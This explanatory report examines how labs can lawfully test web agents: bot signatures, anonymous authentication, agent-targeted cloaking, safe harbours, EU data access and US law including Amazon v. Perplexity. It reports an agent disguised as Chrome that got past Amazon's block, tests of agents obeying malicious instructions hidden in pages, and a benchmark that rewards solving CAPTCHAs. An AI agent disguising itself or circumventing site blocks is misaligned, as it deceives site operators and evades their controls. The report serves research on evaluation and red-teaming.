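Chowdhury replies that sites are already closing themselves off crudely, because their current tools can't distinguish research crawlers from commercial ones. If a site can name research as a permitted purpose, it can admit researchers and still charge for training. But any crawler can declare that its purpose is research. If commercial scrapers do so, sites will probably either stop accepting the declaration or demand proof, and requiring proof could lead to the approved list that EFF fears.

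In the cloaking study, sites refused the name ChatGPT-User far more often than the name of an unknown research bot, which only 5.7% of them refused. A university that declares its agent under an unfamiliar name may therefore lose access to few sites today, although sites served by Akamai refused the unknown bot 32% of the time. If sites moved to lists of approved agents, an unfamiliar name would become a disadvantage, even with a valid signature.

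The scraping industry made a related case to the IETF working group in November 2025. In *Mission-Critical Web Data Use Cases & Web Bot Auth Implications*, McKenna (2025), who runs the web data company Sequentum, predicts that sites will block their "opponents". For example, Walmart might block Amazon's price checks, or the social network X might shut out a group that monitors hate speech. McKenna adds that some sites already send false data to visitors they want to deter, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

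McKenna proposes instead letting anyone read public pages and accrediting companies by how they use the data, much as auditors certify a company's security practices. This might work for companies that collect prices, but it doesn't help much with tests of web agents, because agents can also fill baskets and send messages, and accrediting data use doesn't limit those actions. McKenna also concedes that important scraping projects routinely ignore robots.txt and terms of use, which gives sites reason to doubt that voluntary files will be enough.

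Daniel Gillmor, also at the meeting, worried about independent testers. He described a bot that Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, uses to see the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Gillmor also feared that the standard would mainly give well-resourced operators a fast lane. Alissa Cooper questioned whether a bot's identity is a good guide to its behaviour.

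### Anonymous authentication

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, try to protect sites without revealing which bot is visiting. Their system depends on a third party, called an anchor, that sites trust to vet bots:

1. The bot's operator registers with an anchor and shows that it meets the anchor's policy, for instance that it is a registered company or has paid a fee.
2. The anchor issues an endorsement, which the bot can use at many sites.
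3. At a new site, the bot gives a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that it has a valid endorsement which doesn't reveal whose it is. It can do this only once per site in a given period, so it can't collect several allowances with one endorsement.
4. The site, or a service working for it, gives the bot an anonymous pass that is good for a limited number of requests.

The site learns which anchor vetted the bot, but not which bot it is. It can still set limits for each bot and require all bots to meet certain conditions. But it can't block a particular bot by name, keep a list of favoured bots, or audit what any individual bot did.

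A group of universities could act as an anchor for research by vetting test agents and requiring them to stay under a request limit. A shop could then admit all of these agents without being able to single out the lab that had criticised it. Small labs might also not need to build a reputation with thousands of sites.

The disadvantage is that the shop couldn't tell which lab's agent had caused a problem. If one agent left 50 fake reservations, the shop would have to complain to the anchor or stop accepting any of its members. The anchor couldn't identify the lab from the pass either, because the system hides that link from it too. Anonymous authentication is therefore a reasonable answer to EFF for tests that only read pages, but tests that place orders or send messages need someone the operator can hold responsible.

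The proposal is less developed than Web Bot Auth. Rescorla and Barnes describe it as work in progress that has not had significant security analysis. The working group still gave it as much time as Web Bot Auth on the agenda for its July 2026 meeting, with 40 minutes for each (IETF, 2026).

### Different pages for recognised agents

Once a site recognises an agent, the site can show that agent a different page from the one people see. This is called cloaking, and it can make a test less realistic. A site might give agents a simpler layout, which would raise their scores, or leave out prices, which would lower them. Meunier and Major's draft lists "Providing different content to bots" among its use cases.

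In October 2026, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* measured how often websites respond differently to bots and browsers. The study's software fetched each page under a browser's name and under various bots' names within a minute or two. It also repeated the browser fetch several times to see how much the page changed by itself. Across 4,705 popular sites, requests under the name ChatGPT-User received the same page as the browser on 74%, a refusal on 21%, and an altered page on 5%.

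Most of the altered pages were not aimed at AI. The unknown bot received altered pages on 2.9% of sites, and using an AI name raised that by only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on the name. Many of the altered pages were shorter versions served to any visitor that is not a browser. In the clearest case of deliberate treatment, a major news publisher served AI agents a page with a bank's sponsored text, while browsers and Google's search crawler received the page without it.

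Rare alterations can still change results. The study had six language models answer questions from the bot's and the browser's versions of a page. When the bot's version was shortened, the share of pages with materially different answers was 61 to 78 percentage points higher than when the models read two copies of the browser's version. A benchmark would probably mark many of those answers wrong, even though the agent had correctly read the page it received.

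These figures may not hold for tests that use signatures, because the study's bots had names but no signatures, and a site may be more willing to write special pages for an agent it can identify with confidence. The software also skipped login, search and basket pages, where shopping tasks mostly take place, and it compared only text.

A separate key for the test agent makes the problem worse, because it lets a site treat the test differently from ordinary agent traffic. A company testing its own agent could avoid this by using the same key for tests and customer traffic, but then the site couldn't exclude the test from its statistics or limit it separately. Anonymous authentication would stop a site from picking out one lab's agent, but the site could still show all bots a different page than it shows people.

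Testers can check for cloaking by comparing the pages an agent receives with those served to a visitor that the site doesn't recognise as a bot. The cloaking study used automated software that identified itself as a browser, which conflicts with honest identification, but a person with an ordinary browser can do the same check without that conflict. The tester would save the pages the agent received, have someone open the same addresses at about the same time, and load each page twice to see what changes even without cloaking.

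Comparing a random sample of pages is enough to detect widespread cloaking and is faster than checking every page by hand. If one or more sites altered 5% of the pages in a test, a random sample of 60 would include at least one altered page about 95% of the time.

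## Access agreements and safe harbours

Rule files and signatures help a site decide which requests to accept, but they don't stop its owner from suing a lab or control what the lab publishes. Written permission can cover both. An access agreement is written permission from a site's operator that sets the scope and conditions of a test. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow stated rules. It can cover all such researchers, so labs don't have to negotiate individually.

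### Permission in security research

Someone who looks for security flaws in a company's website may break its terms of use or an anti-hacking law, even if they intend to report them. Many companies therefore publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out the systems that outsiders may test (the scope), the methods they may use and how to report a flaw. Some also run a bug bounty, which pays for useful reports.

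GitHub, one of the 15 sites in WebVoyager, has such a programme. The company promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations of its policy. It treats research under the policy as authorised under American computer-misuse law, waives claims against researchers for bypassing technical protections, and exempts them from some site rules.

Companies can also exclude particular kinds of test. IBM rules out tests that damage a system, impair access to it or extract data, as well as phishing and similar tricks. If researchers stay within these limits, IBM doesn't count their work as a data breach. This also helps IBM, because some privacy laws require it to report breaches.

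In 2022, HackerOne, which runs disclosure and bounty programmes for other organisations, introduced a standard text called the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. Its adopters include the travel search site Kayak and the software company GitLab, according to Computer Weekly. HackerOne now enables it by default for new programmes, and argues that standard wording saves researchers from interpreting a different policy for every company.

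Kayak gives outsiders standing permission to test its systems, but only to look for security flaws. A lab that wants to test whether an agent can find a cheap flight on Kayak would need separate permission, which could take the same legal form.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In January 2026, HackerOne announced a second standard text, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, for research on AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). The statement is less than a page long, and a company that adopts it makes the promises in its own name.

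The statement authorises "Good Faith AI Research", which means testing, evaluating, investigating or correcting a possible flaw, vulnerability or unintended outcome. Researchers must design the work to avoid harming anyone and use the results primarily to make the system or its users safer or more secure. A test of whether a shopping agent buys things its user didn't ask for would fit this definition. A leaderboard that ranks agents by how many tasks they complete might not, because its main use is to compare products.

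The company must also own or control the AI system, and the researcher must report the research to the company while its programme is active. A lab that published its results without reporting them to the company could therefore lose the protection.

In return, the company exempts the research from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". It also promises not to sue the researchers or report them, even if they bypassed technical protections. If someone else sues them, the company will state that the research was in good faith, provided the researchers ask and the company has the information. It does not promise to pay for their defence.

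The terms describe the researcher's duties mostly through examples of bad faith: withholding findings until the company pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, taking sensitive data, or copying the system to build a competing one. The last example matters because many people who test web agents also build them. Emergence AI could test a rival's agent under these terms, but would probably breach them by using the test recordings to train its own. Researchers who are unsure about a test should ask the company first.

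HackerOne's guide to its safe harbours says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection retroactively. It says that if the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. However, the statement that companies adopt does not include these rules, and the guide names nobody who could settle a dispute.

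It is unclear how many companies have adopted the AI version. Unlike the security version, it is off by default, and companies that opt in get a badge on their HackerOne page. The launch announcement lists Anthropic, Lufthansa and Uber among HackerOne's customers but does not name any that have adopted the AI version. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, a report on the launch by the news site CyberScoop, does not name any either.

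### Protection from lawsuits and from account bans

A promise not to sue is of little use to researchers who can no longer log in, and HackerOne's statement doesn't mention account suspensions. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, propose a separate protection for each problem. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

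"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and found that their terms of service prohibited many kinds of safety research. It also describes researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator. The paper withholds most of the other details to protect the researchers, so it doesn't show how often suspensions happened.

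Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its disclosure policy. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. It would also have independent reviewers assess applications for access, let researchers appeal suspensions, and restore wrongly suspended accounts.

Researchers would also have to test only systems within the scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

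For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of the legal safe harbour is that the company is not the sole judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over this in their security policies. A company with that power can wait to see the findings and then decide that its promise never applied. It is most likely to exclude researchers who found something embarrassing, and they are the ones who most need the protection.

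Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to involve outsiders in account access. In the first, a university or nonprofit approves researchers, gives them access through its own API key and takes responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's user data. They acknowledge that this option could fail if companies picked only a few partners or excluded their critics. In the second, the company keeps control but publishes its criteria, replies by a deadline with reasons, and allows appeals.

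One objection is that attackers could pretend to be researchers. The paper's answer is that protection depends on what people did, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can examine the conduct afterwards. It is less convincing for accounts, where the company has to act before it knows the facts, and even less so for websites, where bot detection allows or blocks an agent within a single visit. A technical safe harbour for web-agent tests would therefore need advance registration, for example by giving the site a public key to verify the test agent's signatures.

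### What developers have done since

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by six of the paper's authors, still reports that no major developer offers comprehensive protection.

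CyberScoop reported that by January 2026 OpenAI was selecting outside testers through applications and commissioning their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. It also had a separate programme for research on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy allowed researchers to take only the steps needed to show that a vulnerability exists, and asked them to coordinate with the company on when to publish. Both companies give outsiders some access, but OpenAI decides who does its commissioned testing and what they test, and Anthropic's policy covers only security flaws.

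### Data access under EU law

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists several companies whose sites a web agent might well use, including Booking.com, AliExpress, Temu and Zalando. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine.

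For public data, researchers apply directly to the platform. For internal data, a national regulator vets them first. The regulator of the country where the platform is established makes the decision, which for most platforms means Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants must meet seven conditions:

- they belong to a research organisation;
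- they are independent of commercial interests;
- they disclose their funding;
- they can keep the data secure and confidential;
- they ask only for data that the research needs;
- the research concerns systemic risks in the EU, including how platforms reduce them;
- they will publish the results free of charge.

If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform can suggest how to provide access, but the detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, let the regulator decide. The Irish regulator can also end access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions, according to Mondaq. A platform therefore can't refuse researchers because it dislikes their topic, a protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted from independent review.

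In practice, the process has been slow and demanding. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own application in *If at first you don't succeed*. They filed it on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Romania's 2024 presidential election had prompted their team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, to seek TikTok data on paid political content. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of the seven conditions.

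The team couldn't prove that they were university researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. The application also fell short on data security and on justifying the data they requested. Goanta and Iamnitchi had written it like a funding proposal, and concluded that it should have been written like a legal filing. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Universities that apply together also need contracts that settle who is liable for a security incident.

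Other applicants have done no better. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported an EU official's statement that no researcher had yet obtained access. Regulators had still approved no applications in mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026). The Commission has gone further in enforcing access to public data, fining X and accepting commitments from AliExpress.

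Article 40 entitles researchers to data that Booking.com holds, but even if it worked smoothly, it would not authorise them to test a web agent on the site, for example by having it reserve rooms. Its most useful feature as a model for a testing scheme is that the decision-maker doesn't work for the platform. Much of the burden on applicants comes from the sensitivity of the data. A test that uses invented customers and mostly public pages would avoid a good part of that burden, so a scheme for such tests could require much less paperwork.

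### Consent from third-party sites

Researchers can lack a clear way to get permission even for a test that involves only one company. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether consumer chatbots give different health advice to different people. They invented users who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, and adapted questionnaires on topics such as vaccination into conversations. They wanted to test the chatbots through the web pages that patients use, because a programming interface may leave out the memory, cookies and safety filters that shape the answers.

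Terms of service, rate limits, CAPTCHAs and other bot detection restricted large-scale testing. Gorijavolu and colleagues compare their position to that of security researchers before safe harbours became normal, and write that "no reliable permission pathway exists". They call for safe harbours that let independent teams test at scale through the browser, with rate limits, audit logs and privacy safeguards.

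The paper describes one team's experience and doesn't survey companies' policies. It doesn't report that the team asked a company for permission and got no answer, or discuss HackerOne's AI safe harbour, which might cover some of this work at a company that had adopted it. The claim still seems broadly right, because researchers can't rely on a safe harbour without knowing which companies offer it, and bot detection stays on even if a company promises not to sue.

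Each of the schemes above binds the owner of the system under study. A health chatbot has one owner, but a web-agent test involves the agent's developer and the operator of every site the agent visits. HackerOne states that adopters can't authorise research on other companies' AI systems and that their promises don't bind third parties. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* contain a similar warning.

Suppose a lab tests a developer's agent on a travel site. If the developer has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour, it won't sue the lab, but the travel site can still sue the lab or block the agent. The site couldn't solve this by adopting the same text, which covers AI systems and not booking pages. Permission from the site alone wouldn't be enough either, because testing whether the agent obeys a harmful instruction, for instance, might break the developer's usage policy.

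To test two companies' agents on all 136 sites in Online-Mind2Web, a lab would need up to 138 permissions, one for each site and each company. Some operators would refuse or never reply, and those that agreed would probably be friendlier to agents than the rest. The remaining sites would therefore be a biased sample, much as they are when blocked sites drop out.

A standard agreement would reduce the work, though not the bias. One model from the security field is *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* by CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It is a collection of clauses that organisations can combine and edit. A similar collection for web-agent tests would let a shop choose its limits without drafting a contract from scratch.

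### Analysis: clauses for a web-agent test

The clauses below are a proposal that adapts existing terms to web agents. They assume an agreement between one lab and one site operator.

| Clause | What it would settle | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which pages, actions and agents the permission covers | HackerOne's safe harbours apply only to the systems a programme lists |
| Time window | When the lab may test, with lasting protection for work done then | HackerOne's AI statement applies while a programme is active, and its guide rules out retroactive withdrawal |
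| Rate | How many sessions may run at once, and how many pages each may load | IBM bans tests that impair access |
| Accounts | Which accounts the agent may use, and a promise not to ban them | The technical safe harbour of Longpre and colleagues |
| Data | What the lab may record, keep, share and use for training | Longpre and colleagues' duty to delete other people's data; ServiceNow's ban on training |
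| Stopping | Which events end a run, and who can halt the test | Longpre and colleagues' duty to stop when data is exposed; the Irish regulator's power to end access |
| Publication | What the lab may publish, and when | Article 40's duty to publish; the usual 90 days for security flaws |
| Liability | Which claims the operator gives up, and who pays for mistakes | GitHub's promise not to sue, for the first part only |

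An access agreement has to define **scope** in more detail than a security policy does. A list of systems isn't enough, because searching, filling a basket and placing an order all happen on the same website. The agreement should also list the actions the agent may take and name the agent's developer, whose own terms the lab still has to follow.

**Rate and time window** depend on each other. The university in the earlier example had 120 runs. If each could last 30 minutes, as in *ClawBench*, and only one could run at a time, the test could take 60 hours. A one-week window would leave time for retries and let the operator exclude its busiest hours. The rate limit should count sessions and pages rather than requests, because a single page can generate dozens of requests.

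**Accounts** need technical as well as legal protection. The operator should either supply them or register the ones the lab creates, and tell its bot-detection company to expect the agent's signing key. If the evaluation is testing how the defences respond to the agent, the defences should stay on, but the operator should still restore any account they suspend.

Test data includes screenshots, which may show reviewers' names or sellers' phone numbers. The lab could keep complete recordings for a fixed period so that others can check its scores, and publish only versions with personal details removed.

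Both sides should be able to stop testing. The lab's software would end a run when the agent left the permitted pages, and the operator would have a phone number to call to pause the whole test. The agreement should let the lab publish whatever it had completed before the test stopped. Otherwise an operator could suppress results it disliked by halting the test early.

The lab should not need the operator's approval to publish. The operator could have, say, two weeks to point out factual errors, and the lab would withhold details of any security flaw for 90 days. Ordinary success rates don't need the 90-day delay. The agreement should also require the lab to report blocked tasks separately, since no technical check can enforce this.

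The **liability** clause has the weakest precedent. A promise not to sue doesn't settle who pays if the agent orders 40 jackets that the shop has to collect and restock. The lab could accept such costs up to a fixed limit. When several universities take part, one could sign for all of them, which would avoid some of the negotiation that Goanta and Iamnitchi describe. The agreement should also name an independent person to decide whether the lab kept to the rules.

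Neither side can waive the claims of someone who hasn't signed the agreement, such as a marketplace seller who packs a fake order or a traveller who loses the last room to a fake booking. The scope clause therefore has to keep the agent away from other people's goods and bookings, unless those people have also agreed to the test.

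## The law when there is no agreement

A lab that tests a web agent on a site without the operator's permission could face four kinds of claim in the United States: computer misuse, breach of the site's terms, circumvention of technical protection, and fraud through invented customers. The closest case so far, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns a commercial shopping agent, not a benchmark. It makes computer misuse claims harder to win against some agent developers but gives little protection to people who test agents.

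### Computer misuse

The main federal anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A law firm's summary, Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), lists what a site owner has to prove in a civil claim. The defendant must have:

- intentionally accessed a computer;
- lacked authorisation, or gone beyond it;
- obtained information by doing so;
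- obtained it from a "protected computer", which in practice includes any web server;
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

The CFAA is also a criminal law, and prosecutors don't have to prove the $5,000 loss for the basic offence.

Courts have narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in recent years. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not if they look up permitted information for an improper purpose. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that scraping pages open to everyone probably isn't access without authorisation. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that researchers who planned to test job sites for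 discrimination with fake profiles and vacancies would not violate the CFAA by breaking the sites' terms.

An older Ninth Circuit case is less favourable to testers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent and continued after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The court held that the continued use was unauthorised access, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains.

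Under these cases, a tester who reads public pages faces little CFAA risk. Registering an account for the test is probably also safe at first, even under an invented name. The risk rises sharply if the operator tells the lab to stop and the agent keeps logging in.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's own computer. It includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site.

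Amazon repeatedly refused to allow this. According to its complaint, as reported by PPC Land, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and identify its agents, as Amazon's Conditions of Use require. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and a similar California law.

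On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she also called the question close. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March. It cancelled the order on 4 August.

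The appeal judges reasoned as follows:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that word refers to a person or an organisation. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
2. Under *Van Buren*, accessing a computer means entering it.
3. Only the user's browser exchanged requests with Amazon. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers did not enter Amazon's.
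4. The user therefore accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not.
5. If the statute is ambiguous, courts should interpret it against liability, a principle called the rule of lenity. Amazon's interpretation could have made its own customers criminally liable for using the Assistant.

The California law defines access more broadly, but the judges reached the same result because it also focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Amazon had argued, for instance, that the Assistant might not choose the best price for a customer.

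Step 3 is open to dispute. Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions belonged to Perplexity, because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the site. The judges accepted that the Assistant did more than passively collect data, and left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as accessing a site. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman warns that this leaves an "undefined and currently invisible line" between a company that supplies a tool and one that uses it.

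### The undeclared agent

Much of the dispute was about the User-Agent header. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. This seems relevant to whether the access was authorised, but the court did not decide that question. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that because the judges found no access by Perplexity, they did not need to decide whether it had authorisation or had caused $5,000 of loss.

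The decision therefore doesn't establish that an agent may disguise itself, for example by presenting itself as Chrome. The disguise could still count against the tester in a contract or fraud claim.

### What the decision left open

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its two hacking claims on the evidence so far. No trial has taken place, and the case continues in the district court. The judges said they were not addressing tort claims, and in a footnote they left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Courts outside the western states do not have to follow the decision.

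On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the accusation is that Perplexity told the court something its own servers contradicted. If this means that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly, it would undermine step 3. Amazon's own expert had earlier conceded, according to PPC Land, that Perplexity sent no direct requests, so Amazon would need new evidence.

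The evening before, Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests about three weeks later, though the timing alone doesn't show that the block was the reason. Constantin notes that both of Amazon's moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

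### Does the reasoning cover a benchmark?

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the court could attribute the access to customers who wanted to shop with their own accounts. A benchmark has no such customers, and the lab is the user because it writes the task, registers the account and starts the agent. The court's reasoning would therefore make the lab responsible for the access rather than excuse it.

The answer may also depend on where the browser runs. Only the first row of this table comes from the decision, and the others are inferences from it.

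| Arrangement | Machine that contacts the site | Who probably accesses the site |
|---|---|---|
| A customer uses an agent in a browser on their own computer | The customer's | The customer |
| A lab tests a company's agent in a browser on the lab's computer | The lab's | The lab |
| A lab tests an agent whose browser runs on the developer's servers | The developer's | Unclear: the lab, the developer or both |
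| A company tests its own agent on its own servers | The company's | The company |

The decision is therefore most useful to a developer when other people test its agent on their own machines. Cooley warns that agents carry more risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay, and a company that benchmarks its own agent on its own servers can't attribute the access to anyone else.

A lab would have to argue in its defence that it had authorisation. If it uses accounts that the site issued to it, it can reasonably argue this under *Van Buren* and *Sandvig*, because a false name breaks the site's rules but doesn't open any part of the computer that is closed to other customers. The argument is much weaker after a cease-and-desist letter. It is also weaker if the agent has to get past a bot check, because courts have not settled whether a CAPTCHA counts as a barrier under *Van Buren*.

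The number of runs also affects the claim. The judges were worried about making criminals of ordinary shoppers, and a court might have less sympathy for a lab that runs hundreds of sessions under invented names. The rule of lenity would still apply, since it doesn't depend on who the defendant is. In a civil case, the operator would also have to show at least $5,000 of loss. A test as small as *ClawBench* would cost a large site almost nothing in server time. But loss also includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, so a site that spent several days investigating strange accounts could reach the threshold.

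### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. Researchers must design the work to avoid harm and use the results primarily to improve the safety of the type of device or online service they accessed, or of its users.

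Most agent evaluations do not fit this definition. A benchmark that measures how often an agent books the right hotel does not test for security flaws. A test of whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a page comes closer, but the flaw it tests for is in the agent, while the computer the lab accesses without permission belongs to the hotel site. The lab could plausibly argue that the results protect people who use agents on such sites, but this stretches a definition written for research that tests the computer being accessed.

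Another part of the policy, more useful to testers, directs prosecutors not to charge people with exceeding authorised access merely because they broke a public website's terms of service. The department's announcement gives examples of conduct that isn't enough by itself for a charge, including creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. A test account on a shopping site is not on that list but seems similar.

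The policy only guides federal prosecutors. It doesn't stop a site owner from suing or a state from prosecuting, and the department can change it.

### Breach of terms

A site's terms are probably the greatest legal risk for a careful tester. The operator only has to prove that the lab agreed to the terms and broke them in a way that entitles the operator to a remedy. It doesn't have to prove hacking or a $5,000 loss. Registering an account usually requires clicking to accept the terms. If the terms ban automated use or false names, each test account may breach them from the first day.

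A company can win the argument about hacking and still lose its case, as hiQ did. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the two sides then agreed to a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban. That figure is a poor guide to what a university would owe, because it was negotiated and hiQ sold products based on LinkedIn's data. A small test that causes no measurable loss is more likely to lead to a court order to stop, a closed account and legal costs.

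A tester who never registers is less likely to be bound by a site's terms. American courts usually enforce those terms only if visitors had fair notice of them and did something that showed agreement. A link at the bottom of a page often isn't enough notice. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California held that Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out.

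The same principles apply to the rule files described earlier, such as terms.txt and agent-permissions.json. A lab whose software downloads and reads the file can hardly deny that it had notice. It is less clear that continuing to use the site then shows agreement, but the argument that it does is stronger for software built to follow the file than for a person who never saw the link to the terms.

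A site can also give notice during a test. Amazon showed Muse users a message that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", and added that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions. A lab would struggle to explain why its agent closed such a message and carried on, so the test software should treat it as an instruction to stop.

According to Ropes & Gray, a breach of terms can also support claims for unfair competition and for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property. A competitor of the site is more exposed to an unfair competition claim than a university is. Trespass to chattels usually requires some damage to the server or its performance, so low request rates are a good defence.

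Lawyers for researchers have begun to challenge the scope of website terms, but the full effect of their arguments is not yet known, according to Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*.

### Circumventing technical protection

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. These works include website content, so a site's operator can argue that its bot check is such a measure. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a case about software for buying tickets in bulk, a federal court in California found that Ticketmaster was likely to win this argument about its CAPTCHA.

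*ClawBench* fails an agent that doesn't solve a CAPTCHA, so the benchmark may reward agents for acting unlawfully. An agent that stops, or hands the CAPTCHA to a person as Operator does, carries less legal risk.

Instead of proving its actual loss, an operator can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. In the earlier example, sites blocked an agent on 30 of 200 tasks. If the agent had circumvented all 30 blocks and each counted as one act, the total would be between $6,000 and $75,000. A court must waive the damages if a university shows that it did not know, and had no reason to know, that it was breaking the law. A lab that installed software specifically to evade bot detection would have difficulty showing this.

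The DMCA's exceptions for security research don't help much on someone else's website. The permanent exception for security testing requires permission from the computer's owner or operator. A broader exemption allows research on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, but it also requires permission for research on someone else's computer.

The US Copyright Office reviews temporary exemptions to the DMCA every three years. In the review that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for one that would let them bypass protections on generative AI systems to study problems such as bias. The Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office accepted that the research was important, but found that the obstacles to it came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from the DMCA, so an exemption would not remove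 them.

That reasoning applies at least as strongly to web agents. A company can close an account or refuse a request whether or not the DMCA applies. The proposed exemption also concerned access to AI systems, so it would not have let a lab get past the defences of the shops an agent visits. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. To help web-agent tests, a proposal would have to name bot detection on ordinary websites and show that the DMCA itself is preventing the research.

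### Invented customers and fraud law

Test accounts often use invented identities, such as Alex Green in *ClawBench*. Xiao and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to fraud law because many believe the narrower reading of the CFAA and the exceptions to the DMCA leave only civil claims. Fraud can be a crime, and those protections don't cover it.

The paper began with the team's plan to test commercial age-verification systems with simple disguises and various identity cards. The team designed the study to avoid unauthorised access, but then found that fraud law was the bigger problem because they would have to submit false data. They found similar issues in web scraping, audits of AI systems, and studies that use "sock puppets" (accounts made to look like those of ordinary users).

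Xiao and colleagues divide a deception into four parts: the deceiver, the means, the target and the purpose. In a typical web-agent test, a lab deceives a site's registration system, and sometimes its staff, with an invented name and a new email address in order to see how an agent performs.

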